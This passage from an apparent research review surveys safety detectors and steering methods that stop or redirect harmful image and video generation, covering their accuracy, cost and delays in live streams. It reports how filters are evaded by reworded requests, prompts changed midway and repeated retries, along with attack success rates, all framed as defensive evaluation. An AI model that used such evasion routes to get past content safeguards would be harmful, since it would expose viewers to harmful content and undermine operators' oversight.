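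CSTI isolates the prompt's effect by subtracting a run without the prompt. If a user uploads a picture and the generator receives it in both runs, much of the picture's contribution may cancel out, so CSTI might miss a harmful combination of innocent text and an innocent picture.

The training labels also tie these detectors to the prompt. In-Generation Detection and CSTI are trained on requests labelled harmful because of the collection they came from or the concept they name, whatever picture results. Li and colleagues do this on purpose, since they want to stop risky requests even when these would not produce a harmful picture. On Z-Image-Turbo, however, Wang and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of the pornographic prompts in one collection of reworded requests, and 16 per cent of those in I2P, produced a pornographic picture. On the full version of Z-Image, CSTI flagged 93 per cent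 of the nudity prompts in the same reworded collection and 96 per cent of those in I2P. The two versions of the generator may behave differently, and the studies may have used different prompts from each collection, but CSTI probably stopped many pictures that would have been harmless. These are false positives if the aim is to stop harmful output, though they may suit an operator who wants to turn away people trying to evade the filter.

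Harmless prompts that sound alarming are another useful test, because a detector that judged only the picture should let nearly all of them through. Li and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,600 such prompts from OVERT, a test set by Cheng and colleagues, after adapting the trainable ones on 200 others. The text classifier wrongly flagged 38 per cent, In-Generation Detection about 16 per cent, and CSTI 5 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Alarming wording therefore seems to affect the signals inside the generator too, though much less than it affects the text classifier. The comparison doesn't show how many harmful requests the adapted detectors still caught.

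In-Generation Detection's accuracy fell from 91 per cent at step 5 to 81 per cent at step 15, then rose to 90 per cent at step 50. If the detector relied only on the forming picture, its accuracy should improve steadily as the picture sharpens. The dip may occur because the noise mostly reflects the prompt at first and the picture later, with neither very clear in between.

FlowGuard and InGuard's latent detector learned from labels on finished pictures and never receive the prompt, so they are more likely to be judging what the generator is drawing. But neither has a published test on requests reworded to evade filters, and Wang and colleagues leave resistance to such rewording as future work for SAGE. The detectors most closely tied to the prompt therefore have the best evidence on reworded requests.

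A direct test would run each prompt from many random starting latents, keep the prompts that produce harmful video in only some runs, and measure whether the detector can tell those runs from the same prompt's harmless ones. Because the prompt doesn't change between runs, the detector could distinguish them only by using information about the picture. None of the four papers reports this test.

### Time saved, and the cost of a new generator

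Li and colleagues found that stopping a request after step 15 cut the time from 2.7 to 0.8 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 62 to 23 seconds on Z-Image. Across the five generators, the saving was between 61 and 72 per cent. Monitoring a harmless request to the end barely changed peak memory, but they don't report how much time monitoring added.

The savings for the other methods are counts of skipped steps, not measured times. In-Generation Detection could skip 45 of 50 steps, FlowGuard could skip 30 of 50 if it stopped at step 20, and InGuard could skip between 50 and 56 per cent. InGuard's figure excludes the time taken by SAGE, which re-encodes the prompt for each word or word fragment it examines.

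Yang, Fan and colleagues report that FlowGuard's linear decoder cut the time to make a preview from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds. The 8.1 seconds seems too long for decoding one picture, since Li and colleagues generated an entire picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2.4 seconds. It may include the time to load the decoder.

FlowGuard is the easiest of the four to move to a new generator, because the classifier stays the same and only the linear decoder has to be fitted, using unlabelled pictures. However, it missed about a third of harmful pictures on two of the four new generators. Yang, Huang and colleagues got about 90 per cent accuracy with In-Generation Detection on three versions of Stable Diffusion, but these versions are closely related.

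InGuard and CSTI must be retrained for each generator. At CogVideoX's 113 seconds per clip, one processor would take about 65 days to generate the 50,000 examples in InGuard's largest training set. CSTI's 400 examples per concept would take under 13 hours, and less if the operator stopped each run at step 15. However, CSTI needs both guidance runs, so a generator that works without guidance would need extra computation for every request, harmful or not.

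## Does early detection work on larger video models, and what does it cost?

Pang and colleagues tested Latent Variable Defense on three small generators. The larger version of CogVideoX has 5 billion parameters and takes roughly two to four minutes per clip, depending on the processor, so stopping early could save more time there, but there is less evidence that early detection works on it. One detector can find pornography in CogVideoX's latents, but only after denoising has finished. Another system checks the same model about a fifth of the way through, but for quality rather than harm.

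### A pornography detector for CogVideoX

Khatri and Prabhu cut 160 long videos into 11,039 ten-second clips, 5,086 from adult websites and 5,953 from YouTube. They turned the clips into CogVideoX latents and trained two small classifiers to distinguish the two groups. Both classifiers use three-dimensional convolutions, which detect patterns across neighbouring positions and moments. The larger one adds a transformer, which relates distant moments in the clip.

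| Classifier | Parameters | Flags that were correct | True positive rate | F1 | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With transformer | 11.3 million | 98.63% | 95.99% | 97.29% | 5.4 ms |
| Convolutions only | 0.32 million | 80.53% | 87.50% | 83.87% | 4.7 ms |

The test set had 1,103 clips. These figures imply that the larger classifier wrongly flagged 1 to 2 per cent of the YouTube clips, and the smaller one 18 to 25 per cent. These are ranges because two tables in the paper disagree about which group had more clips. The larger classifier takes an extra 0.7 milliseconds, which is clearly worthwhile given how many fewer false alarms it produces.

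Both classifiers run after the last denoising step, so they can save only the time spent on decoding. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) timed the stages of CogVideoX on an A100, a data-centre processor, in *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models*. Denoising took 217 seconds and decoding took 4, so the classifiers can save less than 2 per cent of the time spent on a harmful video. Their main advantage over checking the finished video is that they add almost no delay.

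A classifier this fast could run after each of the 50 denoising steps and add about a quarter of a second in total. During generation, however, it would have to classify estimates of the clean latents, which are blurry at first, and Khatri and Prabhu trained their classifier only on finished latents. InGuard classifies such estimates halfway through generation with little loss of accuracy, but for still images rather than video.

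### Why 97 per cent may be too high

Khatri and Prabhu list as a limitation that their training latents came from real videos passed through CogVideoX's encoder, and may differ from the generator's own latents. But elsewhere they describe running the clips through the diffusion model as well, and they mention classifiers trained on generated latents. They also report a negligible drop in performance when the generator starts from an image or a video instead of text, but give no figures. It is therefore unclear whether the 97.29 per cent includes any generated video. If it doesn't, it measures how well the detector recognises real pornography in compressed form. Generated pornography may look different, for instance because bodies merge or change shape.

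The clips from adult sites and YouTube may also differ in compression, lighting, camera work and editing. A classifier could rely on any of these differences instead of the content, and this would work equally well on the test clips, which came from the same sites. The adult group includes animation, while the YouTube categories that Khatri and Prabhu name are cooking, sports, education, news and vlogs. If few of the YouTube clips were animated, the classifier may have learned to associate animation with pornography. A better test would include harmless clips that resemble the harmful ones, such as medical videos or massage lessons.

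The test is smaller than the number of clips suggests, because each source video supplied 69 clips on average, many of which presumably show the same people in the same room. Khatri and Prabhu kept all the clips from one source in the same part of the data, so the classifiers weren't tested on footage from videos they had trained on. But if the test set contains a tenth of the sources, it has only about 16 independent videos, and one unusual video could noticeably change the score.

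It is also unclear how much of each clip the classifiers received. Khatri and Prabhu report that the stored latents take up about 1.2 gigabytes. But ten seconds of video at 24 frames per second makes 60 latent slices, and at two bytes per number, 11,039 such clips would take up about 114 gigabytes. Either the published size is a misprint or the classifiers were trained on a small part of each clip.

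The detector covers only one kind of harm, and its design may not suit some others. The transformer receives no information about the order of its inputs, so shuffling them would not change its answer. The convolutions do register order, but only over short stretches. This hardly matters for pornography, which is usually recognisable at any moment, but it could matter for harms that depend on a sequence of events, such as a push at the top of a staircase.

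Khatri and Prabhu also claim that their detector is more than 1,000 times faster than SafeWatch, the guard model that reads finished videos. They took SafeWatch's time of 3 to 5 seconds from the SafeWatch paper instead of measuring it on the same processor. SafeWatch also checks for several kinds of harm and explains its verdicts, and Khatri and Prabhu acknowledge that a one-to-one comparison isn't fair. They also conclude that their detector is more accurate, but they give no accuracy figure for SafeWatch on their clips.

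*Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, though for images rather than video. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and the researchers trained a version that takes latents as input instead of pixels. When used to steer an image generator away from inappropriate pictures, the latent version worked about as well as ordinary CLIP and needed less computation. This suggests that latents keep much of the information needed for a safety check, though the speedup was far less than a thousandfold.

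### What larger models reveal before the last step

In *Pulling The REINS*, Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm inside nine open video models with up to 5 billion parameters, including CogVideoX and Wan2.1. They generated videos from risky prompts, recorded the networks' internal activity early in denoising, and labelled the finished videos with a safety classifier. For each video, they averaged the recorded activity over all positions and steps to get one list of numbers. They then calculated the direction in which these lists differed most between safe and unsafe videos. That single direction accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation related to safety.

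The labels came from generated videos, so this evidence avoids the main doubt about Khatri and Prabhu's test. However, Kundu and colleagues aimed to steer the generators rather than build a detector, and they report no true or false positive rates. Their "early" period can cover the first half of the run, and a signal averaged over 25 of 50 steps can't justify stopping at step 5. Averaging over the whole clip could also hide a brief harmful moment.

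Cao and colleagues tested detection on a fast streaming generator derived from the smallest Wan2.1 model. They trained linear classifiers on two signals from the last denoising step of each chunk of video. The classifier that used the network's internal activity ranked a harmful chunk above a harmless one 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one that used summary statistics of the clean latent.

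These scores are well below what Khatri and Prabhu's results would suggest, even though both teams read the signal at the end of denoising. Cao and colleagues tested generated videos with four kinds of harm, including harmful sequences of actions, and used much simpler classifiers. A small transformer applied to the model's internal activity raised the score to 90 per cent. An operator with access to the model may therefore do better with this activity than with the latent alone, but would need a new classifier for each model whose internal activity differs.

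### Inspecting CogVideoX midway

Latent Variable Defense decodes a preview at each step it checks. On CogVideoX, one decoding takes 3.99 seconds and one denoising step takes 4.34, so decoding after every step would nearly double the total time.

Kwon and colleagues replaced the decoder, which has 123 million parameters, with a 59,000-parameter network that makes a rough preview from the estimated clean latent. The smaller network reduces computation by keeping the 16 numbers at each position in the latent instead of expanding them into many more, and by making only one frame per latent slice. The preview therefore has about a quarter of the video's frames, but at full height and width. Training the network took 11 hours on one processor and used 33,000 real video clips, without running the video generator.

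Making a preview takes 19.7 milliseconds. ViCLIP, an existing model that scores how well a video matches a text, then compares the preview with the prompt in 19.5 milliseconds. One inspection therefore takes 39.2 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time a denoising step takes.

The system can decide from step 8 onwards and must decide by step 14. It decides before step 14 if the score is clearly high or low and has stopped changing. On average, it decided at step 11 of 50. Some videos take longer to become recognisable. In one example, a dog in a yellow turtleneck was clear within a few steps, while a shark remained ambiguous until much later. Allowing the decision step to vary reduced the error in the predicted score by 14 per cent compared with always deciding at step 11.

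The system flagged 41 per cent of CogVideoX's videos on a standard set of 946 prompts. To check the predictions, Kwon and colleagues let flagged videos finish without interfering. Flagged videos were about 71 percentage points more likely than the others to have low final scores. This is good evidence that the broad content of a CogVideoX video is detectable by about step 11.

Harm may not be detectable by then. ViCLIP's score measures agreement with the prompt, so a violent video that follows a violent prompt scores well. A safety system would need a different classifier, and ordinary ones did little better than guessing on the unfinished pictures that Yang and colleagues used to test FlowGuard. The previews of Kwon and colleagues may be easier to judge because they come from the estimated clean latent instead of the noisy one. But Kwon and colleagues say their scorer misses small faults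 in motion or composition, so a safety classifier might also miss something as small as a weapon in someone's hand.

### How many videos must be stopped for inspection to pay?

Suppose the operator inspects the first $k$ of $N$ denoising steps and then decides. If each inspection takes $c$ seconds and each denoising step takes $d$ seconds, the system saves more time than it uses when the share of videos stopped, $p$, satisfies

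$$p > \frac{k\,c}{(N-k)\,d}$$

In a 50-step CogVideoX run with five inspections, stopping a video avoids 45 steps of 4.343 seconds each, or about 195 seconds. Five previews from the normal decoder add about 20 seconds to every video, so the inspections save time overall only if more than 10 per cent of videos are stopped. Five fast previews add 0.2 seconds, which lowers that threshold to about 0.1 per cent, or one video in 1,000.

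Kwon and colleagues also timed two small decoders by other developers, Turbo-VAED and TinyAE. The table compares all four options, and each inspection time includes scoring by ViCLIP. The last column shows how closely each decoder reproduced real test videos, in decibels (higher is better).

| Decoder | Five inspections | Break-even share | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX's own | 20.0 s | 10.3% | 32.8 dB |
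| Turbo-VAED | 3.1 s | 1.6% | 32.0 dB |
| TinyAE | 0.7 s | 0.35% | 26.6 dB |
| Kwon and colleagues' | 0.2 s | 0.10% | 30.0 dB |

Turbo-VAED could be a useful compromise if the fastest previews are too rough for judging harm. It comes close to the normal decoder's quality in about a seventh of the time. However, the quality figures come from complete videos, and a better decoder can't add detail that the generator hasn't formed yet.

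An operator could also check every video with previews from a fast decoder and use the normal decoder only to confirm flags. If the fast check flagged 6 per cent of videos, decoding each flagged video once with the normal decoder would add an average of about 0.24 seconds across all videos. Cao and colleagues use a similar arrangement for streamed video, where a score that takes 1.8 milliseconds to compute determines when to run a check that takes 322 milliseconds.

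The calculation assumes that five inspections are enough to judge a video and that a harm classifier would be as fast as ViCLIP. If the system inspected every step up to step 11, the break-even share would rise to about 0.26 per cent with fast previews and 26 per cent with the normal decoder. The calculation also assumes that stopping a video immediately frees the processor for other work, which may not be true if a service generates several videos in a batch. It leaves out the cost of collecting examples and training the classifier.

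Videos that the system stops by mistake also count towards the break-even share, but stopping them saves processor time only if the customer gives up. If the customer tries again, the new run can use up most or all of the time saved.

The break-even share also depends on the generator. The largest Wan2.1 model, with 14 billion parameters, takes 67 seconds per denoising step for an 81-frame video at 720p, so stopping after step 5 saves about 50 minutes. The smaller Wan2.1 model uses the same decoder, which takes 1.7 seconds for 49 frames at a lower resolution. If decoding time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, five normal previews on the large model would take about 38 seconds, and the break-even share would be 1.2 per cent. The share is much higher for a generator with very few steps. If CogVideoX needed only four steps, one normal preview after the second would take 4 seconds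 and stopping there would save less than 9, so nearly half of all videos would have to be stopped to break even.

### The saving for the whole service

The next table shows how five inspections would change the total processor time of a service that runs CogVideoX, compared with denoising every video to the end.

| Share of videos stopped | Normal decoder | Fast previews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9.2% | +0.1% |
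| 1% | +8.3% | −0.8% |
| 10% | +0.2% | −8.9% |
| 50% | −35.8% | −44.9% |
| 100% | −80.8% | −89.9% |

Pang and colleagues report a tenfold saving for Latent Variable Defense, which corresponds to the bottom row, where every video is stopped. Even in that row, CogVideoX would need fast previews to save as much, because with the normal decoder a stopped video still takes 42 seconds instead of 217, about a fivefold saving. Kwon and colleagues' system can save a lot of time because poor videos are common. Harmful requests are probably much rarer on most services, so the 1 per cent row is a better guide to what a harm detector would save.

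## How can a video be stopped when viewers watch it as it is made?

If an operator stops a CogVideoX run at step 11, no one sees any of the video. On a live stream, viewers watch the first frames while the generator makes the later ones, so they may have already seen harmful frames by the time a detector correctly flags the video.

Several developers now have generators of this kind. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a preview system that produces continuous video at 24 frames per second and responds to the user's inputs. *SANA-Streaming* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits incoming video at the same speed on one consumer graphics card, for uses such as live broadcasting. A prompt filter can check the opening request in either case, but it can't predict where a user will steer the scene or what a camera will film.

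### A four-step generator leaves little to inspect midway

Streaming generators are fast because they need few denoising steps. Runway's *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) describes how the company builds such a generator. Runway first converts a model that processes a whole clip at once into one that makes each frame from the frames before it. It then trains a faster copy to match the original's output in a few steps per frame instead of many.

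Self-Forcing, the open generator that Cao and colleagues used in their study of streamed video, comes from a similar process. It makes an 81-frame clip at 16 frames per second in seven chunks. Each chunk has three latent slices, which the decoder turns into 12 frames (nine for the first chunk). The generator makes each new chunk from the prompt, fresh noise and a record of the chunks it has already made.

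With Self-Forcing, which generates video in chunks, it makes more sense to check each finished chunk before anyone sees it than to stop partway through one. Latent Variable Defense was most accurate with previews from 20 steps, but Self-Forcing takes only four steps per chunk, which leaves three unfinished states to check. The four steps took about one second in total, so stopping after the first would save three quarters of a second, and the detector would have to rely on the blurriest estimate. Once the chunk is finished, the latent is clean, decoding takes another 0.63 seconds, and stopping still saves the work of making all the later chunks.

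### Runway's live checks

*Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system Runway has built for the real-time models it plans to release. Runway first checks the user's input. It must do this faster than for an ordinary video because the user is waiting for the stream to start. If the input passes, the stream begins, and Runway sends frames to a classifier while the user watches. If the classifier finds prohibited content, Runway halts the stream. A final check covers the whole video before the user can download or share it.

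The classifier is CoPE-B, made by the company Zentropi. It compares content with a written policy and outputs 1 or 0. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each judgement, which makes it faster than expected for its size. A review takes less than half a second on average.

McDowell writes in one passage that a viewer might see something prohibited for less than a second, and in another for less than half a second. The longer figure may include the time to send the frames and stop the stream, but McDowell doesn't explain the difference. Neither figure is a guaranteed maximum, because some reviews must take longer than the average.

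In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content. McDowell acknowledges that some borderline inputs passed it and produced glimpses of prohibited content, including nudity, before the stream stopped.

Runway hasn't published error rates for the system, a bigger gap than the uncertainty about half a second. The exposure figures apply only when the classifier flags the content, and if it doesn't, the viewer may watch all of it. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the documentation for the version that accepts images and video, gives accuracy figures only for text and states that no public benchmark yet covers its image classification. On text, the model caught 98 per cent of sexual content but only 56 per cent of violent content. Its accuracy on video frames could be quite different, and Runway would need to measure each category separately to find out.

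### How many frames a delay lets through

At 16 frames per second, a chunk of 12 frames lasts 12 / 16 = 0.75 seconds. Suppose the chunk is harmful from its first frame, and the service shows it immediately while a check runs for half a second. The viewer sees 0.5 × 16 = 8 harmful frames before the stream stops. If the check takes one second, the viewer sees 16 frames, the whole chunk and a third of the next one. At 24 frames per second, the same delays let through 12 and 24 frames.

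The service could instead hold each chunk until it has been checked. The viewer sees none of the harm that the checker catches, but everything appears half a second later, including the scene's response to the viewer's instructions. This delay stays constant as long as each check takes less time than the chunk takes to play and doesn't slow down the generator. If a check took one second, a single checker would fall a quarter of a second further behind with every chunk, so the service would need two checkers taking turns.

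Cao and colleagues tried both arrangements with the image checker that examined every frame. Holding the chunks reduced the average number of harmful frames shown from 9.36 to 7.27, so the late check accounted for only a small part of the harmful frames that got through.

The difference of about two frames may be an underestimate, though. In the show-first test, viewers saw no harm in 74 per cent of the streams from unsafe requests, although only 22 per cent of those streams were free of harm. That is hard to explain if the service showed every chunk in full before checking it.

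### Measuring what the viewer has seen

An attack success rate counts whole videos, so it can't distinguish a stream that stopped after a few harmful frames from one that ran to the end. Cao and colleagues instead measure exposure, the number of harmful frames shown before the stream stops:

$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$, $\nu$ (nu) is the first harmful chunk, $\tau$ (tau) is the chunk at which the system stops the stream, and $N$ is the number of chunks. Suppose chunks 3 to 7 each contain 12 harmful frames, and the system stops the stream at chunk 5, before the viewer sees that chunk. The viewer has seen chunks 3 and 4, so the exposure is 24. It would have been 0 if the system had stopped at chunk 3, and 60 if it had never stopped.

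Exposure doesn't measure how bad a frame is or how many people see it. Eight frames of gore count the same whether they reach one user or a broadcast audience of thousands.

The dataset has 1,597 streams, 600 from harmless requests and 997 from unsafe ones. The unsafe requests cover pornography (300), violence and gore (300), disturbing imagery (200) and harmful sequences of actions (197). Each unsafe request comes in two versions, one that starts with the harm and one that shows a harmless scene first. Cao and colleagues used 639 streams for training and calibration, and compared the methods on 599 others, 374 of them unsafe.

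Four image-based tests and a video language model (a language model that can also process video) labelled every chunk automatically. A chunk counted as harmful if any of the five flagged it.

### When to call the expensive checker

The video language model is also the most accurate checker in the study. However, it needs more memory than the generator does, and using it on every chunk means examining nearly every frame of every harmless stream. Cao and colleagues therefore use a cheap detector to decide when to call it:

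1. When the generator finishes denoising a chunk, a small classifier reads the activations of a layer about a third of the way through the network and gives the chunk a score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the viewer sees the chunk as soon as it is decoded.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the system holds the decoded chunk while the video checker examines it, which takes 0.32 seconds.
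4. If the checker finds harm, the stream ends without showing the chunk. Otherwise the system shows it and continues.

A false alarm from the lightweight detector triggers one extra call to the checker rather than ending someone's stream, so the operator can set the detector's threshold low. In the main setting, the checker examined about five of the 81 frames in an average harmless stream.

Cao and colleagues also tried a threshold designed to limit how many harmless streams ever trigger a call to the checker. They aimed for 1 per cent, but 3.5 per cent did, partly because they had only 112 harmless streams for calibration. The checker cleared every harmless stream that triggered a call, so none was stopped.

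Having the detector add up its suspicion scores over several chunks before calling the checker didn't help. It left 2.43 harmful frames, compared with 2.35 when the detector judged each chunk separately. Harm usually persists once it starts, so the first harmful chunk tends to score high enough to trigger the checker. Adding up the scores helped only when there was no checker and the detector was allowed to wrongly stop just 1 per cent of harmless streams. In that case it reduced exposure from 18.82 to 11.61 harmful frames.

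Designers of detectors for streamed text face a similar choice. The detector in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) checks a chatbot's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and flags it only after two suspicious tokens in a row. The first flag fell in the right sentence about 86 per cent of the time, and accuracy was about two points lower than when a similar model read the full text. With video, though, waiting for a second suspicious chunk would show the viewer another 12 frames.

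### Exposure, interruptions and cost

The table compares the methods on the 599 streams. Exposure is averaged over unsafe requests, and detector time over all streams. "Detector" means the low-compute classifier inside the generator.

| Method | Exposure (frames) | Harmless streams interrupted | Frames checked per harmless stream | Detector time per stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 46.25 | 0% | 0 | 0 s |
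| Prompt filter | 0.00 | 0% | 0 | 0.04 s |
| Image checker, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 0.9% | 11.0 | 2.24 s |
| Image checker, every frame | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 | 4.55 s |
| Video checker, random chunks | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 | – |
| Video checker, first three chunks | 4.51 | 1.3% | 32.8 | – |
| Detector alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 | under 0.01 s |
| Detector, then image checker | 8.26 | 1.3% | 5.1 | 1.95 s |
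| Detector, then video checker | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 | 0.56 s |
| Video checker, every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 | 1.85 s |

Combining the detector with the video checker left 1.44 more harmful frames than checking every chunk, but examined only a fifteenth as many harmless frames. A similar amount of checking on random chunks left 37.20 harmful frames, so the detector is good at choosing which chunks to check. Checking only the start of each stream misses harm that begins later, and one such schedule left an average of 32 frames of late-starting violence.

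Viewers of the unsafe streams saw an average of 2.35 harmful frames, or about 0.15 seconds. They saw no harmful frames in 81 per cent of these streams, and about 12 on average, or a whole chunk, in the rest.

The interruption rates are less certain because the test included only 225 harmless streams. A rate of 0.4 per cent is one stream, and 1.8 per cent is four. That difference is too small to tell which of the two methods interrupts fewer people, but the detector's rate of 4.4 per cent when it acts alone is clearly higher than 0.4 per cent.

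The detector times in the table understate how much time the combined method could save a real service, because most of the test streams came from unsafe requests. For a harmless stream, seven checks at 0.32 seconds each take about 2.3 seconds. Running the detector first reduces the average to 0.14 seconds, about a sixteenth as long.

Running the detector before the video checker helps viewers less than it helps the operator. If the service held every chunk for the video checker, the stream would run a constant 0.32 seconds late. With the detector first, most chunks appear immediately, and the occasional flagged chunk causes a short pause. The service could hide these pauses by delaying the whole stream by 0.32 seconds, but then viewers would wait as long as if the video checker checked every chunk.

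On the researchers' hardware, both delays are small compared with the 1.87 seconds Self-Forcing needed to make a 0.75-second chunk. They would be more noticeable on a system fast enough to keep up with playback.

Holding chunks until they are checked matters more when the checker is accurate. With holding, the video checker stopped about 68 per cent of the unsafe streams before any harm appeared, and the average exposure was 0.91 frames. If the service instead showed each chunk while the checker examined it, viewers would see about five frames of each harmful chunk before the stream stopped. Showing the chunks that had been stopped in time would raise the average exposure by roughly 3.5 frames.

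Pornography was the easiest category, and sequences of actions were the hardest. When the harm started immediately, the combined method left 0.32 frames of pornography and 3.89 frames of harmful action sequences. Checking every chunk reduced the figure for action sequences to 0.86, so most of those 3.89 frames came from chunks that the detector didn't flag.

Cao and colleagues also tested the method on longer streams of 21 chunks, about 16 seconds instead of five. Without a safeguard, viewers would see 134 harmful frames. With about the same amount of checking, the combined method reduced this to 8.78 frames. When it checked about 20 frames per harmless stream instead of 7, viewers would see 3.76 harmful frames, and it interrupted one of 236 harmless streams.

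The figure of 2.35 frames is probably a little optimistic. When Cao and colleagues retrained the detector three times with different random starting points, exposure ranged from 3.17 to 4.36 frames. They had settled on their main detector before running this test, so they didn't pick the best result, but an operator who trains a new detector should expect exposure in the higher range.

### Requests that a prompt filter misses

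The prompt filter, a video language model that decides from the text whether to refuse a request, had the best result in the table. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe requests and none of the harmless ones, and the eight unsafe requests it let through produced no harm. A good filter is enough for these unsafe requests because they all name the harm they ask for, even when they open with a harmless scene. The main test therefore shows how live detectors compare with each other, but not that a service needs one.

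Three further tests used requests that are harder for a filter to catch. In the first, a language model reworded the 366 blocked requests, and 154 of the new versions passed the filter. In the second, the researchers wrote 509 requests that never name any harm. The third changed the prompt partway through the stream. The table shows the average exposure in frames.

| Requests | No safeguard | Detector, then video checker | Image checker, 2 frames per second | Video checker, every chunk |
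|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 46.25 | 2.35 | 12.10 | 0.91 |
| Reworded | 14.93 | 2.59 | 4.85 | 1.67 |
| Harm never named | 7.91 | 3.26 | 2.08 | – |
| Prompt changed midway | 10.93 | 6.63 | 4.02 | 1.48 |

On reworded requests, the combined method left viewers with almost the same exposure to harm as in the main test. This is encouraging, but rewording itself removed much of the harm, and about two thirds of these streams showed no harm even without a safeguard. The method removed nothing from disturbing scenes that started immediately, and running the video checker on every chunk did little better.

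When the request didn't name the harm, the simple image checker did better than the combined method, though it examined about twice as many harmless frames. Cao and colleagues explain that this kind of harm is usually visible in a single frame, and that they had trained the detector on openly harmful requests. Retraining the detector on some of the new streams cut its exposure on the others from 3.89 frames to about 2.7.

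These requests included 130 for ordinary footage in risky settings, such as an amateur boxing match or a slaughterhouse filmed for a news report. About 24 per cent of them produced content that was automatically labelled harmful. Some services might allow blood in such a video, so stopping it would not always be right.

The combined method did worst when the prompt changed during the stream, which interactive products let users do. The generator's record of earlier chunks still holds the harmless opening, so the activations that the detector reads change later than the picture does. When the prompt changed to pornography, the method reduced exposure only from 16.73 to 12.96 frames.

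An operator could reduce this problem by filtering each new instruction as it arrives. The operator could also send the next few chunks to the video checker regardless of the detector's score, since the checker left only 1.48 frames when it examined every chunk. Cao and colleagues didn't test either measure.

Users can also try again after a stream stops, and each attempt can show a little before the system halts it. A limit on exposure per stream therefore doesn't limit what a persistent user sees in total. With up to four attempts per request, total exposure rose from 2.53 to 8.28 frames for the combined method, and from 0.91 to 2.34 when the video checker examined every chunk.

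### Do the labels match what people would block?

The video checker helped create the labels used to score it, which could make every method that uses it look better. Cao and colleagues tested this by having SafeWatch, an unrelated guard model, label the same chunks. With those labels, exposure was 28.84 frames without a safeguard, 21.92 with random checks and 0.66 with the combined method. The exposure figures depend heavily on how the chunks are labelled, but the ranking of the methods didn't change.

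Fifty participants also judged 790 chunks without knowing the prompts or the automatic labels. If borderline chunks count as harmful, the participants agreed with 96 per cent of the automatic flags, and the automatic labels caught 83 per cent of the chunks they judged harmful. For the 70 streams that participants judged in full, exposure was 48.6 frames without a safeguard, 3.1 with the combined method and 1.2 with the video checker on every chunk. This result is the best evidence that the reduction is real, though 70 streams is a small sample.

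The detector also worked without retraining on LongLive, another streaming generator. Together, the detector and the video checker reduced exposure from 50.99 to 2.40 frames. Both generators derive from the same small Wan2.1 model, so this result doesn't show that the detector would work on a generator with a different design.

The automatic labels and the participants' judgments each covered a single chunk, which lasts at most three quarters of a second. A harmful sequence, such as the push at the top of a staircase, could span several chunks that each look harmless, and the study would then record no exposure.

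## Is it better to stop a harmful video or to steer it towards a harmless one?

The detectors described so far are all used to stop the video. A service can instead steer it by changing the prompt or the generation so that the user gets a harmless video close to the original request. Published steering methods often cut the rate of harmful videos by more than half, but they rarely bring it near zero, and they can change harmless videos too.

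### Rewriting the prompt

TrajShield, the defence by Zou and colleagues that forecasts how a scene will develop, uses its forecast to rewrite the prompt. It needs no access to the video model, because a separate language model does all the work:

1. The language model splits the prompt into a fixed scene (people, place and visual style), a sequence of actions with a beginning, middle and end, and the user's purpose, such as showing a tense confrontation.
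2. It gives each of the three stages three risk scores between 0 and 1. They cover harm visible at that moment, a harmful change since the previous stage, and harm that the scene is heading towards. Only the highest of the three scores counts.
3. If no stage scores above a threshold, the video model receives the original prompt unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the language model rewrites the action from the first risky stage onwards. It keeps the scene and any earlier stages, and stays as close as it can to the user's purpose.

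Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for the prompt about two men in a heated argument. If the three stages score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, only the ending changes, and the men keep shouting instead of fighting. But a scene clearly heading towards a fight could score 0.6 at the first stage, and then the language model would rewrite the whole action.

Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield on six commercial models with 700 openly harmful prompts, 50 from each category of T2VSafetyBench. The table shows the attack success rate as judged by GPT-4o.

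| Model | Without TrajShield | With TrajShield |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% |
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% |

The average drop is 52 percentage points. Human judges watched videos from three of the models, and their results were within two points of GPT-4o's. The forecast seems to matter, because when a language model cleaned up the prompt without a forecast, the rate on Sora 2 was still 51.6 per cent. Requests reworded with four published methods succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time without the defence, and between about 6 and 21 per cent of the time with it.

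Zou and colleagues also tried 50 real-world unsafe prompts from the data behind SafeWatch, the guard model for finished videos. Without TrajShield, between 20 and 48 per cent of them succeeded, depending on the model. With it, fewer than 6 per cent did, and none succeeded on Veo or Sora. This is encouraging, but 50 prompts are too few to rule out a low failure rate. If the true rate were 5 per cent, a test of this size would still find no harmful videos about one time in 13.

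The researchers measured the effect on harmless videos using 300 captions of everyday activities. Scores for how well the videos matched their prompts barely changed on Sora 2 (0.715 without the defence) and Pixverse, and fell from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo. Everyday captions are an easy test, though, because TrajShield is more likely to interfere with a harmless request for a boxing match or a war film. These averages don't show how often it would.

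Rewriting can also be combined with an output check. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify the risky parts of a prompt and rewrite them, guided by similar harmful and harmless examples. It then checks the whole finished video, clips of about 15 frames, and clips of about 5 frames, and blocks the video if any part looks harmful.

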